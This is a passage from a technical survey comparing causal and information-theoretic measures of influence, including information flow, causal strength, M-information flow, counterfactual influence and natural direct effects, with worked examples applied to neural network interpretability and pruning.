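These results depend on the sender still being able to vary. In the diamond where $Z$ copies $X$, suppose we impose $W$ as well as $Y$, as the definition of the direct effect requires. Because $X$ copies $W$, setting $W$ leaves $X$ only one possible value. In the formula, $a$ can then take only that value, so the numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal and the flow is zero, even though $Z$ still copies $X$.

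The two alternating units have the same problem. The value of 1 bit is correct if we impose only the receiver's present state. In Ay and Polani's expression, we impose the receiver's entire past. From the second step on, this determines the sender's state, because the sender copied the receiver one step earlier, so the formula applied literally gives zero. For zero flow to guarantee causal independence, $A$ must also be able to take all of its values after we have set $S$. Ay and Polani require only that every value of $S$ has positive probability.

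In a neural network, if $S$ contains all components other than the sender and receiver, fixing $S$ also fixes the sender's value, so the flow is zero whether or not the receiver uses that value. A usable measure of the direct effect therefore requires setting the sender's value independently of the variables held fixed.

### Cutting a connection

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, offer a measure that does this. They treat every arrow in the causal model as a wire. To find the strength of the arrow from $X$ to $Z$, they imagine cutting the wire and feeding its loose end with a random value from the usual distribution of $X$. $X$ itself keeps its value, and any other variable that reads it still receives it. If $Y$ stands for all the other direct causes of $Z$, the distribution of $Z$ after the cut is

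$$p_{\text{cut}}(z \mid y) = \sum_{x'} p(x')\, p(z \mid x', y).$$

The strength of the arrow is the relative entropy between the original joint distribution and the new one. Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same. Here it reduces to

$$C_{X \to Z} = \sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\, \log_2 \frac{p(z \mid x,y)}{p_{\text{cut}}(z \mid y)}.$$

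In their example, older people request a vaccine more often, but it protects them less. Cutting the link between vaccination and infection means handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention to be vaccinated. The strength of the link is how much this changes the probability of infection for people of a given age and intention.

The replacement comes from the overall distribution of $X$ because that is all someone with access only to the wire could know. Drawing from $p(x' \mid y)$ would require knowledge of $Y$, and the result would then be the conditional mutual information again. Janzing and colleagues call this ignoring the arrow instead of cutting it, and they show that

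$$C_{X \to Z} = I(X:Z \mid Y) + D\big(p(z \mid y)\,\|\,p_{\text{cut}}(z \mid y)\big),$$

where $D$ is the relative entropy averaged over $y$. If the causes are independent, the second term vanishes. If $Y$ determines $X$, the first term vanishes and the second contains the entire strength of the arrow.

With recorded data and a model of how $Z$ responds, they simulate the cut by shuffling the values of $X$ across cases and recomputing $Z$. The equivalent in a neural network would be path patching with the sender's activation from another prompt chosen at random.

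### Postulates for a measure of causal strength

Janzing and colleagues justify their measure with five postulates:

- If a set of arrows has zero strength, a causal model without those arrows must still be compatible with the independences in the data.
- If the model consists only of $X \to Z$, the strength must equal their mutual information, since nothing else could have produced the dependence.
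- The strength may depend only on how $Z$ responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. They call this locality.
- The strength must be at least as large as the conditional mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ given the other direct causes of $Z$.
- If a set of arrows has zero strength, every subset must too.

The average causal effect, the change in the average of $Z$ when $X$ is changed from 0 to 1, misses the influence of $X$ even when $Z = X \oplus Y$ and the inputs are independent fair bits. Setting $X$ does not change how often $Z$ is 1, so the effect is zero. But $X$ determines $Z$ for each fixed $Y$, and a model without the arrow from $X$ to $Z$ would be incompatible with this dependence. Transfer entropy and directed information violate the postulates because they condition on the receiver's past, which may already contain the message. Janzing and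 colleagues use a noisy version of the example in which two units copy each other. If each copy is wrong 1 per cent of the time, their formulas give a transfer entropy of about 0.06 bits, compared with a causal strength of 0.92 bits. In this version, unlike the error-free one, the copying can also be detected from the recordings.

Their objections to information flow again use $Z = X \oplus Y$. Let $Y$ be a fair bit and let $X$ copy it with error probability $q$. If we set only $X$, $Z$ remains a fair bit, so the flow is zero. This is too small to satisfy the postulates at $q = \tfrac12$, where the conditional mutual information is 1 bit. If we also set $Y$, the flow equals the uncertainty in the copying error, which falls to zero as the copy becomes perfect.

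If $X$ is instead the original bit and $Y$ is the imperfect copy, the joint distribution and the function for $Z$ stay the same. But setting $Y$ no longer affects $X$, so the flow from $X$ to $Z$ is 1 bit for every $q$. This violates locality, because the flow depends on how the two causes came to be related. The strength of the arrow is 1 bit in both arrangements. Even with a perfect copy, cutting the arrow would change $Z$ from a constant 0 to a fair random bit.

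Janzing and colleagues do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy their postulates. But locality has a clear advantage in tests of whether one component sends information to another, because it prevents the sender's own causes from hiding a connection that the receiver uses.

The strength they measure is still neither conserved nor additive across arrows. If one bit goes to $n$ receivers that all copy it, the arrows have a joint strength of $n$ bits. If three arrows each carry the same fair bit to a receiver that takes a majority vote, cutting any one of them changes nothing, so each has zero strength and the three strengths sum to zero. Yet cutting two together gives $\log_2 \tfrac43 \approx 0.415$ bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit.

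### Why the two measures give different numbers

In Ay and Polani's last diamond, $Z$ copies $X$ if $X = Y$ and is otherwise random. When $X = Y = 0$, $Z$ is certain to be 0. After the cut, the loose end receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, so $Z = 0$ has probability $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac34$. The case $X = Y = 1$ is symmetrical, so the strength of the arrow is $\log_2 \tfrac43$, or about 0.415 bits, compared with a flow of 0.311 bits.

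Both calculations compare the actual distribution of $Z$ with the same average, in which one value has probability $\tfrac34$ and the other $\tfrac14$, but they take the mean over different cases. The comparison gives 0.415 bits when $X = Y$ and $\tfrac12 \log_2 \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \log_2 2 \approx 0.208$ bits when $X \neq Y$. Information flow weights these two situations equally, although $X$ and $Y$ never differ without intervention. Causal strength takes the mean only over combinations that occur without intervention, but computing it still requires knowing how $Z$ would respond to the others, because those responses enter through $p_{\text{cut}}$.

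A more general version shows how closely the measures agree. When $X \neq Y$, let $Z$ copy $X$ with probability $r$ and $Y$ otherwise. Ay and Polani's two versions are the cases $r = 1$ and $r = \tfrac12$.

| $r$ | Mutual information of $X$ and $Z$ | The same, given $Y$ | Flow from $X$ to $Z$, imposing $Y$ | Strength of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.193 |
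| 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0.311 | 0.415 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 0 | 0.549 | 0.678 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The observational measures are the same in every row, and both interventional measures rise with $r$. The two interventional measures differ only in intermediate cases. An experimenter who wants to know how much $X$ controls $Z$ in all circumstances has reason to prefer the flow. The strength is closer to the effect of losing the connection in ordinary use.

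### Bits do not measure the size of an effect

The results are less orderly in the running example from the first section, where $A = W$, $B = cA + (1-c)W$, and $c$ is the share of $B$ that comes through $A$.

| $c$ | Flow, setting only $A$ | Flow, also imposing $W$ | Strength of the arrow from $A$ to $B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

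Imposing $W$ fixes $A$, so the corresponding flow is zero throughout. The other two measures detect the connection but do not recover $c$. At $c = \tfrac14$, setting $A$ to $+1$ makes $B$ either $1$ or $-\tfrac12$, while setting it to $-1$ makes $B$ either $\tfrac12$ or $-1$. We can tell from any of these values which setting we chose, so the flow is a full bit. At $c = \tfrac12$, both settings can lead to $B = 0$, so the flow drops to half a bit even though the effect of $A$ on $B$ is larger.

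This happens because information measures how well $B$ distinguishes the values of $A$, and without noise even a tiny difference in $B$ is enough to tell them apart. The problem is worse for continuous variables. Janzing and colleagues show that in a linear system of two series that copy each other, causal strength grows without limit as the noise disappears. A trained network has continuous activations and usually no noise, so the strength in bits could depend mainly on how finely the activations are rounded. If the receiver is the next token, the model's own output probabilities avoid this problem. Otherwise, the change in the receiver's value is a better measure of how much the sender matters. In the running example, flipping $A$ changes $B$ by exactly $2c$.

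### Which interventions to average over

A network's functions determine the result of each intervention, but not how often an experimenter should make each one. Ay and Polani let $A$ keep the distribution it has once $S$ is set, whereas Janzing and colleagues draw the replacement value from the sender's overall distribution. A third option is to use the distribution of the sender's values that transmits the most information, and this maximum amount is called the channel capacity.

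The difference is large for a sender that is rarely active. If $X$ is 1 on one input in a hundred and $Z$ copies it, their mutual information is only 0.081 bits, but the capacity of the connection is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues call the first factual influence and the second potential influence. They prefer factual influence because it reflects changes that occur often, and because sparse data give poor estimates of the effects of rare inputs. The argument from sparse data is weaker for neural networks, which researchers can run as often as they like. But setting a component to values it seldom or never takes may also make the network behave abnormally, as a later section discusses.

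Capacity does not explain the disagreement over Ay and Polani's last diamond. With $Y$ fixed, the flow is greatest when $X$ differs from $Y$ two fifths of the time, but this raises it only from 0.311 to 0.322 bits. That is still below the causal strength of 0.415 bits, because causal strength also uses different weights for the cases it evaluates.

Someone who cuts several arrows must also choose whether to draw the replacement inputs jointly or independently. Suppose that $X$ and $Y$ are copies of the same fair bit and $Z = X \oplus Y$. If someone cuts both arrows into $Z$ and replaces their inputs with a random pair that still match, $Z$ remains 0 and the cut seems to have no effect. An earlier measure by Nihat Ay and David Krakauer keeps such dependences between the replacements. Janzing and colleagues draw each replacement independently, so $Z$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the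 joint strength of the two arrows is 1 bit. In a transformer, the corresponding choice is whether to take the replacements for two heads from the same prompt or from different ones.

Natural direct effects, which a later section defines, avoid averaging over all the sender's values by comparing two particular ones.

### Intrinsic causal contributions

A component can also relay a message without adding anything to it. Causal strength does not distinguish relaying information from adding it, because the locality condition excludes where the sender got its information. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) proposes a measure of what each variable adds.

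In their example, a delay passes from train A to train B and then to train C. B's intrinsic contribution is the delay it adds to what it inherited from A. If the three trains add independent delays with variances of 4, 1 and 1, and each passes on its whole delay, the variance of C's delay is 6. A contributes 4 of this and B contributes 1. Making B run exactly on time would reduce that variance by 5, because it would also stop A's delay from reaching C.

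To define this in general, they assume that each variable is a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. By substituting these functions into one another, they write the target $X_n$ as a function of the noise terms $N_1, \dots, N_n$ alone. The contribution of $X_j$, when the noise terms in a set $T$ are already known, is

$$\text{ICC}(X_j \to X_n \mid T) = H(X_n \mid N_T) - H(X_n \mid N_j, N_T).$$

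The contribution of $N_j$ is how much learning $N_j$ further reduces uncertainty about the target. Variance can replace the entropy $H$, as in the train example. The result may depend on which terms are already known, so it is averaged over all orders of learning them. This average is called a Shapley value, and the contributions of all variables then add up to the total uncertainty of the target.

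Suppose an encrypted bit is $Y = X \oplus N$, where $N$ is a random key. Learning $X$ before $N$ provides no information about $Y$, but learning $X$ after $N$ provides 1 bit, so the average contribution of $X$ over the two orders is half a bit. If $Y$ were equal to $N$ instead, the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ would be the same, but $X$ would contribute nothing. Computing the measure therefore requires knowing the functions that produce the variables, which researchers have for a neural network but often lack in other sciences.

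Experimenters usually can't control the noise terms, so Janzing and colleagues also give an interpretation in terms of the variables themselves. After the direct causes of $X_j$ have taken their values, the experimenter draws a fresh noise value and sets $X_j$ to the value its own function gives for those causes and that noise. This structure-preserving intervention leaves the joint distribution of the observed variables unchanged, whereas an ordinary intervention disconnects $X_j$ from its causes. They conclude that the different measures of influence can coexist because the effect of an action depends on the alternatives to it. If B could have left without waiting for A, B is partly to blame for C's delay, and an ordinary intervention on B captures its share, but if B had to wait, the structure-preserving intervention is more appropriate.

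When $Y$ only copies $X$ and passes it on to $Z$, the intrinsic contribution of $Y$ is zero, even though the arrow from $Y$ to $Z$ may have the greatest possible strength. If an analyst leaves $X$ out of the model, the measure assigns to $Y$ everything that $Y$ copied from $X$. In a network without internal noise, every component is completely determined by its causes, as $Y$ is by $X$. All of the uncertainty then comes from the input, so each head or neuron has an intrinsic contribution of zero, including those that pass on the message. The measure could still be informative about a long answer from a language model, where each randomly chosen token adds its own uncertainty.

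## Tracing one message: statistical and counterfactual dependence

Causal strength measures how much one component affects another, but not what the effect is about. Let $M$ and $K$ be independent fair bits, where $M$ records which of two names appears in a prompt and $K$ records whether the sentence is in the past tense. One component stores both bits, and another reads only the tense:

$$A = M + 2K, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A \ge 2 \\ 0 & \text{if } A < 2. \end{cases}$$

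Changing $M$ changes $A$, and changing $A$ can change $B$. The arrow from $A$ to $B$ has a strength of 1 bit. But $B$ always equals $K$, so the name never reaches $B$.

Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, distinguish two common meanings of "information flow". It can mean that one part of a system drives another, whatever it transmits, or that information about a particular variable, called the message, passes from one part to another. They study the second meaning because many neuroscience experiments depend on it. For example, when someone looks at a hand tool, information about which tool it is might go straight to the areas that recognise objects or pass through the motor cortex first.

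Measures that ignore the message can even suggest the wrong direction. Venkatesh and colleagues describe a scheme in which a transmitter sends a number to a receiver over a noisy channel, and the receiver returns its estimate over a noiseless one. The transmitter then sends the error in that estimate, and the two continue until the estimate is accurate. The number travels from the transmitter to the receiver, but Granger causality is infinite in the opposite direction, because the receiver's latest estimate and the transmitter's own past determine the transmitter's next signal exactly, leaving no prediction error. In the forward direction, the noise always leaves some error.

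### A message must not vanish and reappear

Their framework uses a time-unrolled graph, which contains a separate copy of every component for each time step. Each component has edges to every component at the next step, including an edge to its own next copy that represents its memory. A component's transmissions are a fixed function of what it has just received and a random value that it generates itself. These random values are independent of one another and of the message $M$, which enters only at the start. In a feedforward neural network, the layers take the place of the time steps.

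Venkatesh and colleagues require that if no edge carries information about $M$ at some step, no edge carries any at a later step. The edges include every component's memory, so the message cannot be stored anywhere else. This requirement, which they call the Broken Telephone property, rules out several natural definitions of information flow.

Under the simplest definition, an edge $E$ carries information about a message $M$ if its transmission $X_E$ has nonzero mutual information with $M$. Suppose that $M$ is a fair bit held by component $A$, which has to get it to component $B$. Component $C$ generates another fair bit, $Z$, independently of $M$, sends it to $A$ and keeps a copy. At the next step, $A$ sends $M \oplus Z$ to $B$, and $C$ sends $Z$ to $B$. $B$ recovers the message by computing $(M \oplus Z) \oplus Z = M$.

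While the two bits travel to $B$, neither bit alone shares any information with $M$, since each is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the value of $M$. By the simplest definition, the message has left the system, yet it reappears at $B$. Such arrangements are common in cryptography, where they prevent an eavesdropper on one line from learning the message, and in network coding, where they help a network reach its full capacity.

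We could also count an edge if its transmission becomes informative about $M$ once we know one other transmission. This works in the example, because $I(M : M \oplus Z \mid Z) = 1$ bit. But it fails if the system uses two coins and sends $M \oplus Z_1 \oplus Z_2$, $Z_1$, and $Z_2$ on separate edges, because any two of these together reveal nothing about $M$.

Conditioning on all the other transmissions fails for the opposite reason. Suppose a second copy of $M \oplus Z$ reaches $B$ by another route, and $C$ still holds $Z$ in memory. Every transmission now has a duplicate among the others, so it adds no information once they are known, and no edge seems to carry the message.

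The definition that Venkatesh and colleagues adopt is that an edge $E$ has M-information flow if

$$I(M : X_E \mid X_S) > 0$$

for at least one set $S$ of other edges at the same time step. The set may be empty, so every edge that shares information with $M$ by itself also counts.

To see why this satisfies the requirement, list all the transmissions at one step as $X_1, \dots, X_n$. The chain rule for mutual information gives

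$$I(M : X_1, \dots, X_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(M : X_i \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}).$$

If no edge has M-information flow, every term on the right is zero, so all the transmissions together are independent of $M$. The components compute the next transmissions from these and from new random values that are also independent of $M$, so the next transmissions and all later ones are independent of $M$ too.

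### Unbroken paths and their cost

The definition also guarantees that if a component's output depends statistically on $M$, there is a path to that component from where $M$ entered, and every edge on the path has M-information flow.

The proof supposes that no such chain reaches an output component $O$. It divides the components into a reached group, which contains the input components and everything that an unbroken chain reaches, and an unreached group, which contains the rest, including $O$. No edge from the reached group to the unreached group can have M-information flow, since it would extend a chain. The earliest unreached components receive only edges of this kind, or nothing if they are present at the start, so what they send is independent of $M$. Unreached components one step later receive those transmissions along with more edges from the reached group. These edges add no information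 about $M$, even in combination with the other transmissions, because the definition covers every possible $S$. Repeating the argument for each later step shows that the output of $O$ is independent of $M$, which contradicts the assumption that it depends on $M$.

However, checking every possible $S$ takes a lot of computation. With 21 edges at one time step, each edge has $2^{20}$ sets to try, or about a million. Tracing the paths is quick once the edges with M-information flow are known, but Venkatesh and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed to find those edges may grow exponentially with the number of components.

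M-information flow attributes information to every edge that takes part in a joint transmission. James and colleagues declined to attribute the information in an exclusive-or to either source alone, whereas M-information flow attributes it to both. Including both sources ensures that a path always exists, but leads to a strange result.

### Components that send what they never received

In the coin example, the edge from $C$ to $B$ has M-information flow because $I(M : Z \mid M \oplus Z) = 1$ bit. But $Z$ came from a coin toss, and no edge into $C$ has M-information flow. Venkatesh and colleagues call a component like $C$ an orphan. A map of the edges with M-information flow would show $C$ as a source of the message, even though $C$ has not created information about $M$, since what it sends is independent of $M$ when taken alone.

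One remedy is to trace paths backwards from the output and remove every edge that does not lead back to the input. This removes $C$ from the example, but Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover show in *How else can we define Information Flow in Neural Circuits?* (2020) that this method can also remove the wrong edge.

In their counterexample, two routes lead to the output. On the upper route, one component computes $M \oplus Z$ and another relays it to the output. On the lower route, one component sends the pair $(M, Z)$ to another, which forwards only $Z$. When $M \oplus Z$ and the pair are sent at the same time, $M \oplus Z$ has no M-information flow, because it is independent of $M$ by itself and adds no information about $M$ once the pair is known. The upper route therefore appears broken, and the backward trace removes it. The lower route remains, although it delivers only the random bit $Z$ to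 the output. Venkatesh and colleagues consider this case very unlikely to occur in practice.

Another attempted definition conditions on functions of the other transmissions, such as the $Z$ in the pair $(M, Z)$. This restores the upper route, but orphans can still occur. In its general form, the definition cannot be computed because the possible functions are unlimited.

### Changing the message and nothing else

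$M \oplus Z$ differs from $Z$ in that someone computed it from $M$. Venkatesh and colleagues express this difference as a counterfactual. The transmission on any edge is a function of the message and of all the random values that components have generated so far, which we can write together as $N$:

$$X_E = g(M, N).$$

The message has counterfactual causal influence on the edge if $g(m, n) \neq g(m', n)$ for some messages $m$ and $m'$ and some possible value $n$ of the randomness. For example, if the coin landed on $Z = 0$, changing $M$ from 0 to 1 changes $M \oplus Z$ from 0 to 1, while $Z$ stays at 0.

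An experimenter who sets $M$ can see its effect only by comparing two runs in which $Z$ has the same value. If the experimenter sets $M$ to 0 in many runs and to 1 in many others without fixing $Z$, $M \oplus Z$ is a fair coin toss in both groups. The table applies each criterion to the transmissions in the coin example.

| Transmission | Shares information with $M$ by itself | Has M-information flow | Its distribution changes when someone sets $M$ | Changes when only $M$ changes |
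|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $M \oplus Z$ | no | yes | no | yes |
| $Z$ | no | yes | no | no |

Venkatesh and colleagues prove that counterfactual influence never produces orphans. A component's output is a fixed function of what it receives and its own random value. Changing $M$ alone does not change that random value, so if it also changes nothing the component receives, the output stays the same. Any component that sends an influenced transmission must therefore have received one, unless it is an input component.

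If an output depends statistically on $M$, an unbroken path of transmissions that $M$ counterfactually influences runs from the input components to that output. A transmission that never changes with $M$ is a function of the random values alone, and these are independent of $M$. So $M$ must influence any output that depends on it statistically. By the argument about orphans, $M$ must also influence something that the output component received, and so on back to the start, where only input components can send anything that changes with $M$.

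The proof depends on the fact that a set of transmissions can change only if at least one of its members does. Mutual information has no equivalent property. $M \oplus Z$ and $Z$ together reveal $M$ although neither does alone, which is why the simplest definition failed to trace the message.

Counterfactual influence shows that the message affected a transmission, but not that a receiver could decode the message from it. In another example from Venkatesh and colleagues, one edge carries $M \oplus Z_2$, where $Z_2$ is a coin toss that no component keeps. Changing $M$ flips the transmission, so the edge counts as influenced. But without $Z_2$, no later component can recover anything about $M$ from it. The output contains $M$ only because another edge carries $M$ itself. M-information flow correctly excludes the $M \oplus Z_2$ edge, because no set of other transmissions makes it informative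 about $M$.

### Why recordings cannot reproduce counterfactual influence

Venkatesh and colleagues call a definition observational if it depends only on the joint distribution of the message and the transmissions. No observational definition can guarantee paths and also agree with counterfactual influence in every system.

The proof uses a single component that holds $M$ and tosses the coin $Z$. It sends $M \oplus Z$ along an upper line and $Z$ along a lower one, and a relay on each line passes the bit to the receiver. When $M = 0$, the two lines carry equal bits, either 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, with probability $\tfrac12$ each. When $M = 1$, they carry 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, again with equal probability. Swapping the lines does not change these probabilities.

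An observational definition must therefore treat the two lines alike. Since the receiver recovers $M$, a definition that guarantees paths has to mark at least one line, so it marks both. But $M$ influences only the upper line. A system that sent $Z$ on the upper line and $M \oplus Z$ on the lower one would produce the same recordings, even though $M$ would then influence only the lower line.

An observational definition can avoid this error by giving up the guarantee of a path. Plain mutual information marks only edges that $M$ influences, but it misses both lines in this system. The theorem proves that errors must occur in some systems, but not how common they are in networks that people train.

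Recordings are also less reliable when they omit some components. Venkatesh and colleagues describe systems in which the observed transmissions contain everything needed to explain the output, even though the receiver relies on a hidden component that sends the same information. Deleting the hidden connection would change the output, but the recordings do not show this.

### Pruning networks by estimated flow

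*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021), by Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues, examines whether recordings are still a useful guide in practice. They estimated M-information flow in small trained classifiers, then pruned connections by reducing or removing their weights, to see whether a larger flow predicted a larger effect.

The size of a neuron's information flow about the message does not always predict the effect of removing that neuron. For example, a neuron may compute a feature that is strongly related to the message while all its outgoing weights are zero. The neuron then has a large flow, but removing it has no effect on the output.

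The other counterexample is a gate. Let $M$ be 0 or 1, and let a neuron with the value $G$, independent of $M$, feed into

$$\text{ReLU}(M + G).$$

The result is $M$ when $G = 0$, but when $G = -2$ it is 0 whatever $M$ is. The gating neuron has no M-information flow, and $M$ has no counterfactual influence on it. But removing the neuron lets $M$ through every time, which changes how the output depends on $M$.

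The networks predicted a yes-or-no label from data that included a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. Venkatesh and colleagues traced the label and the attribute as separate messages, calling the flow of the label the accuracy flow and the flow of the attribute the bias flow. A network's bias was how much its output revealed about the attribute.

All of a neuron's outgoing connections carry the same activation, so they defined the flow for a neuron $V$ and then multiplied it by the size of the weight $w_E$ to obtain a value for each connection $E$:

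$$F_M(V) = \max_{S}\, I(M : X_V \mid X_S), \qquad F_M(E) = |w_E|\, F_M(V).$$

The paper describes the multiplication as a heuristic. It gives the right answer for a feature whose outgoing weights are all zero, but not for a feature that feeds into another neuron whose own outgoing weights are zero.

To estimate the mutual information, they trained separate classifiers to guess the message from the activations. If the message is a fair bit and a classifier guesses it correctly with probability $a$, the activations contain at least $1 - H_b(a)$ bits about the message, where $H_b(a)$ is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. For example, an accuracy of 90 per cent implies at least 0.53 bits. They obtained the conditional mutual information by subtracting one such estimate from another, and replaced negative results with zero. These values are only approximate, because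 the difference between two lower bounds is not necessarily a lower bound.

They trained 100 networks from different random starting weights on synthetic data with three features, two of which depended on the protected attribute. Each network had one hidden layer of three neurons. When they gradually pruned the neurons or connections with the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow, bias fell by almost 10 percentage points on average, and accuracy fell by 2 points. Pruning those with the lowest ratio instead increased bias.

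They also removed connections one at a time and compared each one's estimated flow with the resulting fall in accuracy or bias. The table gives the correlations for each layer of connections, from input to output. A positive value means that removing connections with more flow tended to cause a larger fall.

| Data and network | Accuracy flow and fall in accuracy | Bias flow and fall in bias |
|---|---|---|
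| Synthetic, one hidden layer | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.47, 0.03 |
| Census incomes, one hidden layer | 0.77, 0.11 | 0.52, 0.18 |
| Census incomes, two hidden layers | 0.57, 0.51, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.48, 0.10 |
| MNIST digits, five hidden layers | 0.12, 0.19, 0.11, 0.02, −0.03 | 0.04, 0.09, 0.04, −0.03, −0.12 |

Venkatesh and colleagues resampled 1994 United States census data so that two thirds of the men and one third of the women had high incomes. A correlation of 0.77 means that a straight line accounts for about 59 per cent of the variation in the effect of pruning. For the MNIST handwritten digits, the figure never exceeds 4 per cent. The researchers suggest that a single connection matters little in a larger network. The correlations are also low in the last layer of the smaller networks, where two output neurons encode the same answer and removing one connection affects only one of them.

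Part of these correlations may come from the weights, since removing a large weight tends to have a large effect whatever information it carries. Pruning whole neurons gives better evidence for the flow itself, because the ranking of neurons did not use the weights. On the census data, pruning by the ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow also gave a better trade-off than random pruning. The estimates were useful for choosing where to intervene in very small networks, but they could not replace the intervention.

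Two later papers also discuss pruning networks to reduce bias. *Debiasing surgeon* (2024) warns that information about a bias may be spread over many dimensions, in which case it may be impossible to prune the bias out and still have a network that can do its task. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) prunes neurons to minimise an estimate of how much information about the bias an additional classifier can extract from those that remain. Neither method ranks connections by M-information flow.

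This kind of estimate depends on the classifier as well as the network. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) shows that later layers of a network without internal randomness do not generally lose information about a sensitive attribute, even though estimates of that information can change from layer to layer. On the synthetic data, Venkatesh and colleagues had to use nonlinear classifiers because linear ones performed too poorly. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the information is hard to extract.

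### Comparing two inputs that differ only in the message

Researchers who can run a network as often as they like do not have to rely on recordings. Venkatesh and colleagues recommend counterfactual influence for this situation, with the warning that it may identify some irrelevant edges. In a trained network without internal noise, the input is the only source of randomness. If we write the input as $(m, r)$, where $r$ is everything in it apart from the message, the test compares

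$$X_E(m, r) \quad \text{with} \quad X_E(m', r).$$

Testing for counterfactual dependence takes two runs of the network, for example on two prompts that are identical except for a name. A difference on one pair of prompts is enough to show influence, but finding none on a few pairs does not rule it out. The message may pass only when the rest of the prompt has a particular property.

The theorem about paths assumes that the message is independent of everything else in the input. This is seldom true in ordinary text, because words predict one another. Venkatesh and colleagues discuss the same problem in vision experiments. To trace a stimulus's shape and colour separately, they advise showing every combination equally often, so that neither predicts the other. For a language model, this would mean using every name with every sentence.

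A yes-or-no answer is also less useful in a trained network than in examples with bits. Activations are continuous, so changing a name will usually alter most later activations at least slightly. The size of the change is more informative, as it was in the running example.

But a change in what a connection carries need not affect its receiver. In the example of the name and the tense, changing only the name moves $A$ from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3, so the name influences what the connection from $A$ to $B$ carries. To test whether the name reaches $B$, we can run the network on the original prompt and replace only $A$'s activation with its value from the prompt with the other name. $B$ does not change. If we instead take $A$'s value from a prompt with the same name and the other tense, $A$ changes by 2 and $B$ flips, so the connection delivers the tense but not the name.

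## Direct effects, indirect effects and effects along one path

To test whether the name reached $B$, we mixed two prompts in one run, taking $A$'s value from one prompt and everything else from the other. Statisticians reason about similar mixtures when they study how a treatment works. A drug may act on a disease directly, and may also change how much aspirin patients take, which affects the disease. Aspirin is a mediator here, a variable on a path between the cause and the outcome. In a neural network, the cause could be a word in the prompt or a sender's activation, and the outcome could be a receiver's activation or the model's prediction. Any component on a path between them is a possible mediator.

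We find a direct effect by changing the cause while holding the mediators fixed. We can hold them at values we choose or at the values they had before the change, and the two methods can give different answers.

### Total, controlled and natural effects

Let $X$ be the cause, $Y$ the outcome and $M$ the mediator ($M$ was the message in the previous section). For a single case, such as one patient or one prompt, $Y_x$ is the value of $Y$ when we set $X$ to $x$ and let $M$ respond, and $M_x$ is the value that $M$ then takes. $Y_{x,m}$ is the value of $Y$ when we set $X$ to $x$ and $M$ to $m$. These can be nested. For example, $Y_{1,M_0}$ is the value of $Y$ when $X$ is 1 but $M$ has the value it would have had if $X$ were 0.

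Suppose that $M$ copies $X$ and that $Y = XM$. The table gives the effects of changing $X$ from 0 to 1.

| Effect | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y_1 - Y_0$ | $1\cdot 1 - 0\cdot 0$ | 1 |
| Controlled direct, with $M = 0$ | $Y_{1,0} - Y_{0,0}$ | $1\cdot 0 - 0\cdot 0$ | 0 |
| Controlled direct, with $M = 1$ | $Y_{1,1} - Y_{0,1}$ | $1\cdot 1 - 0\cdot 1$ | 1 |
| Natural direct | $Y_{1,M_0} - Y_0$ | $1\cdot 0 - 0\cdot 0$ | 0 |
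| Natural indirect | $Y_{0,M_1} - Y_0$ | $0\cdot 1 - 0\cdot 0$ | 0 |

*Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) defined the natural direct effect, calling it the pure direct effect. Judea Pearl later adopted the definition and renamed it (*Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, 2015). Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) describes a patient who fits the table. The patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin. If we give the drug but keep the patient's aspirin at its earlier level of zero, nothing happens, so the natural direct effect is zero. If we instead fix the aspirin at a dose that lets the drug work, the controlled direct effect is positive.

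Pearl argues that which direct effect to use depends on the decision. A doctor deciding whether to encourage aspirin during treatment needs the controlled direct effect at each dose of aspirin. A manufacturer who plans to remove the headaches the drug causes needs the natural direct effect, because patients would still take different amounts of aspirin for other reasons. Pearl also cites a court ruling on employment discrimination, in which the test is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. This corresponds to a natural direct effect.

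The indirect effect has no controlled version. Isolating it by holding variables constant would require blocking the direct link from $X$ to $Y$, and that link has no variable on it to hold constant.

### Why the effects need not add up

In the multiplication example, the total effect is 1 although both natural effects are zero. The definitions give the difference between the total and the sum of the parts:

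$$\text{total} - \text{direct} - \text{indirect} = Y_1 - Y_{1,M_0} - Y_{0,M_1} + Y_0.$$

This is the interaction between the two routes, the part of the effect that depends on changing both together. If $Y = aX + bM + kXM$ and $M = X$, the natural direct effect is $a$, the natural indirect effect is $b$, and the total effect is $a + b + k$. The multiplication example has $a = b = 0$ and $k = 1$. The interaction can also be negative. If $Y$ is 1 whenever $X$ or $M$ is 1, either route is enough, so all three effects are 1 and the two natural effects add up to twice the total effect.

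Without interaction, the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect. In the example from the first section, $A = W$ and $B = cA + (1-c)W$. Changing $W$ from $-1$ to $+1$ has a total effect of 2 on $B$, made up of an indirect effect of $2c$ through $A$ and a direct effect of $2(1-c)$. The natural indirect effect therefore recovers $c$, unlike information flow and causal strength.

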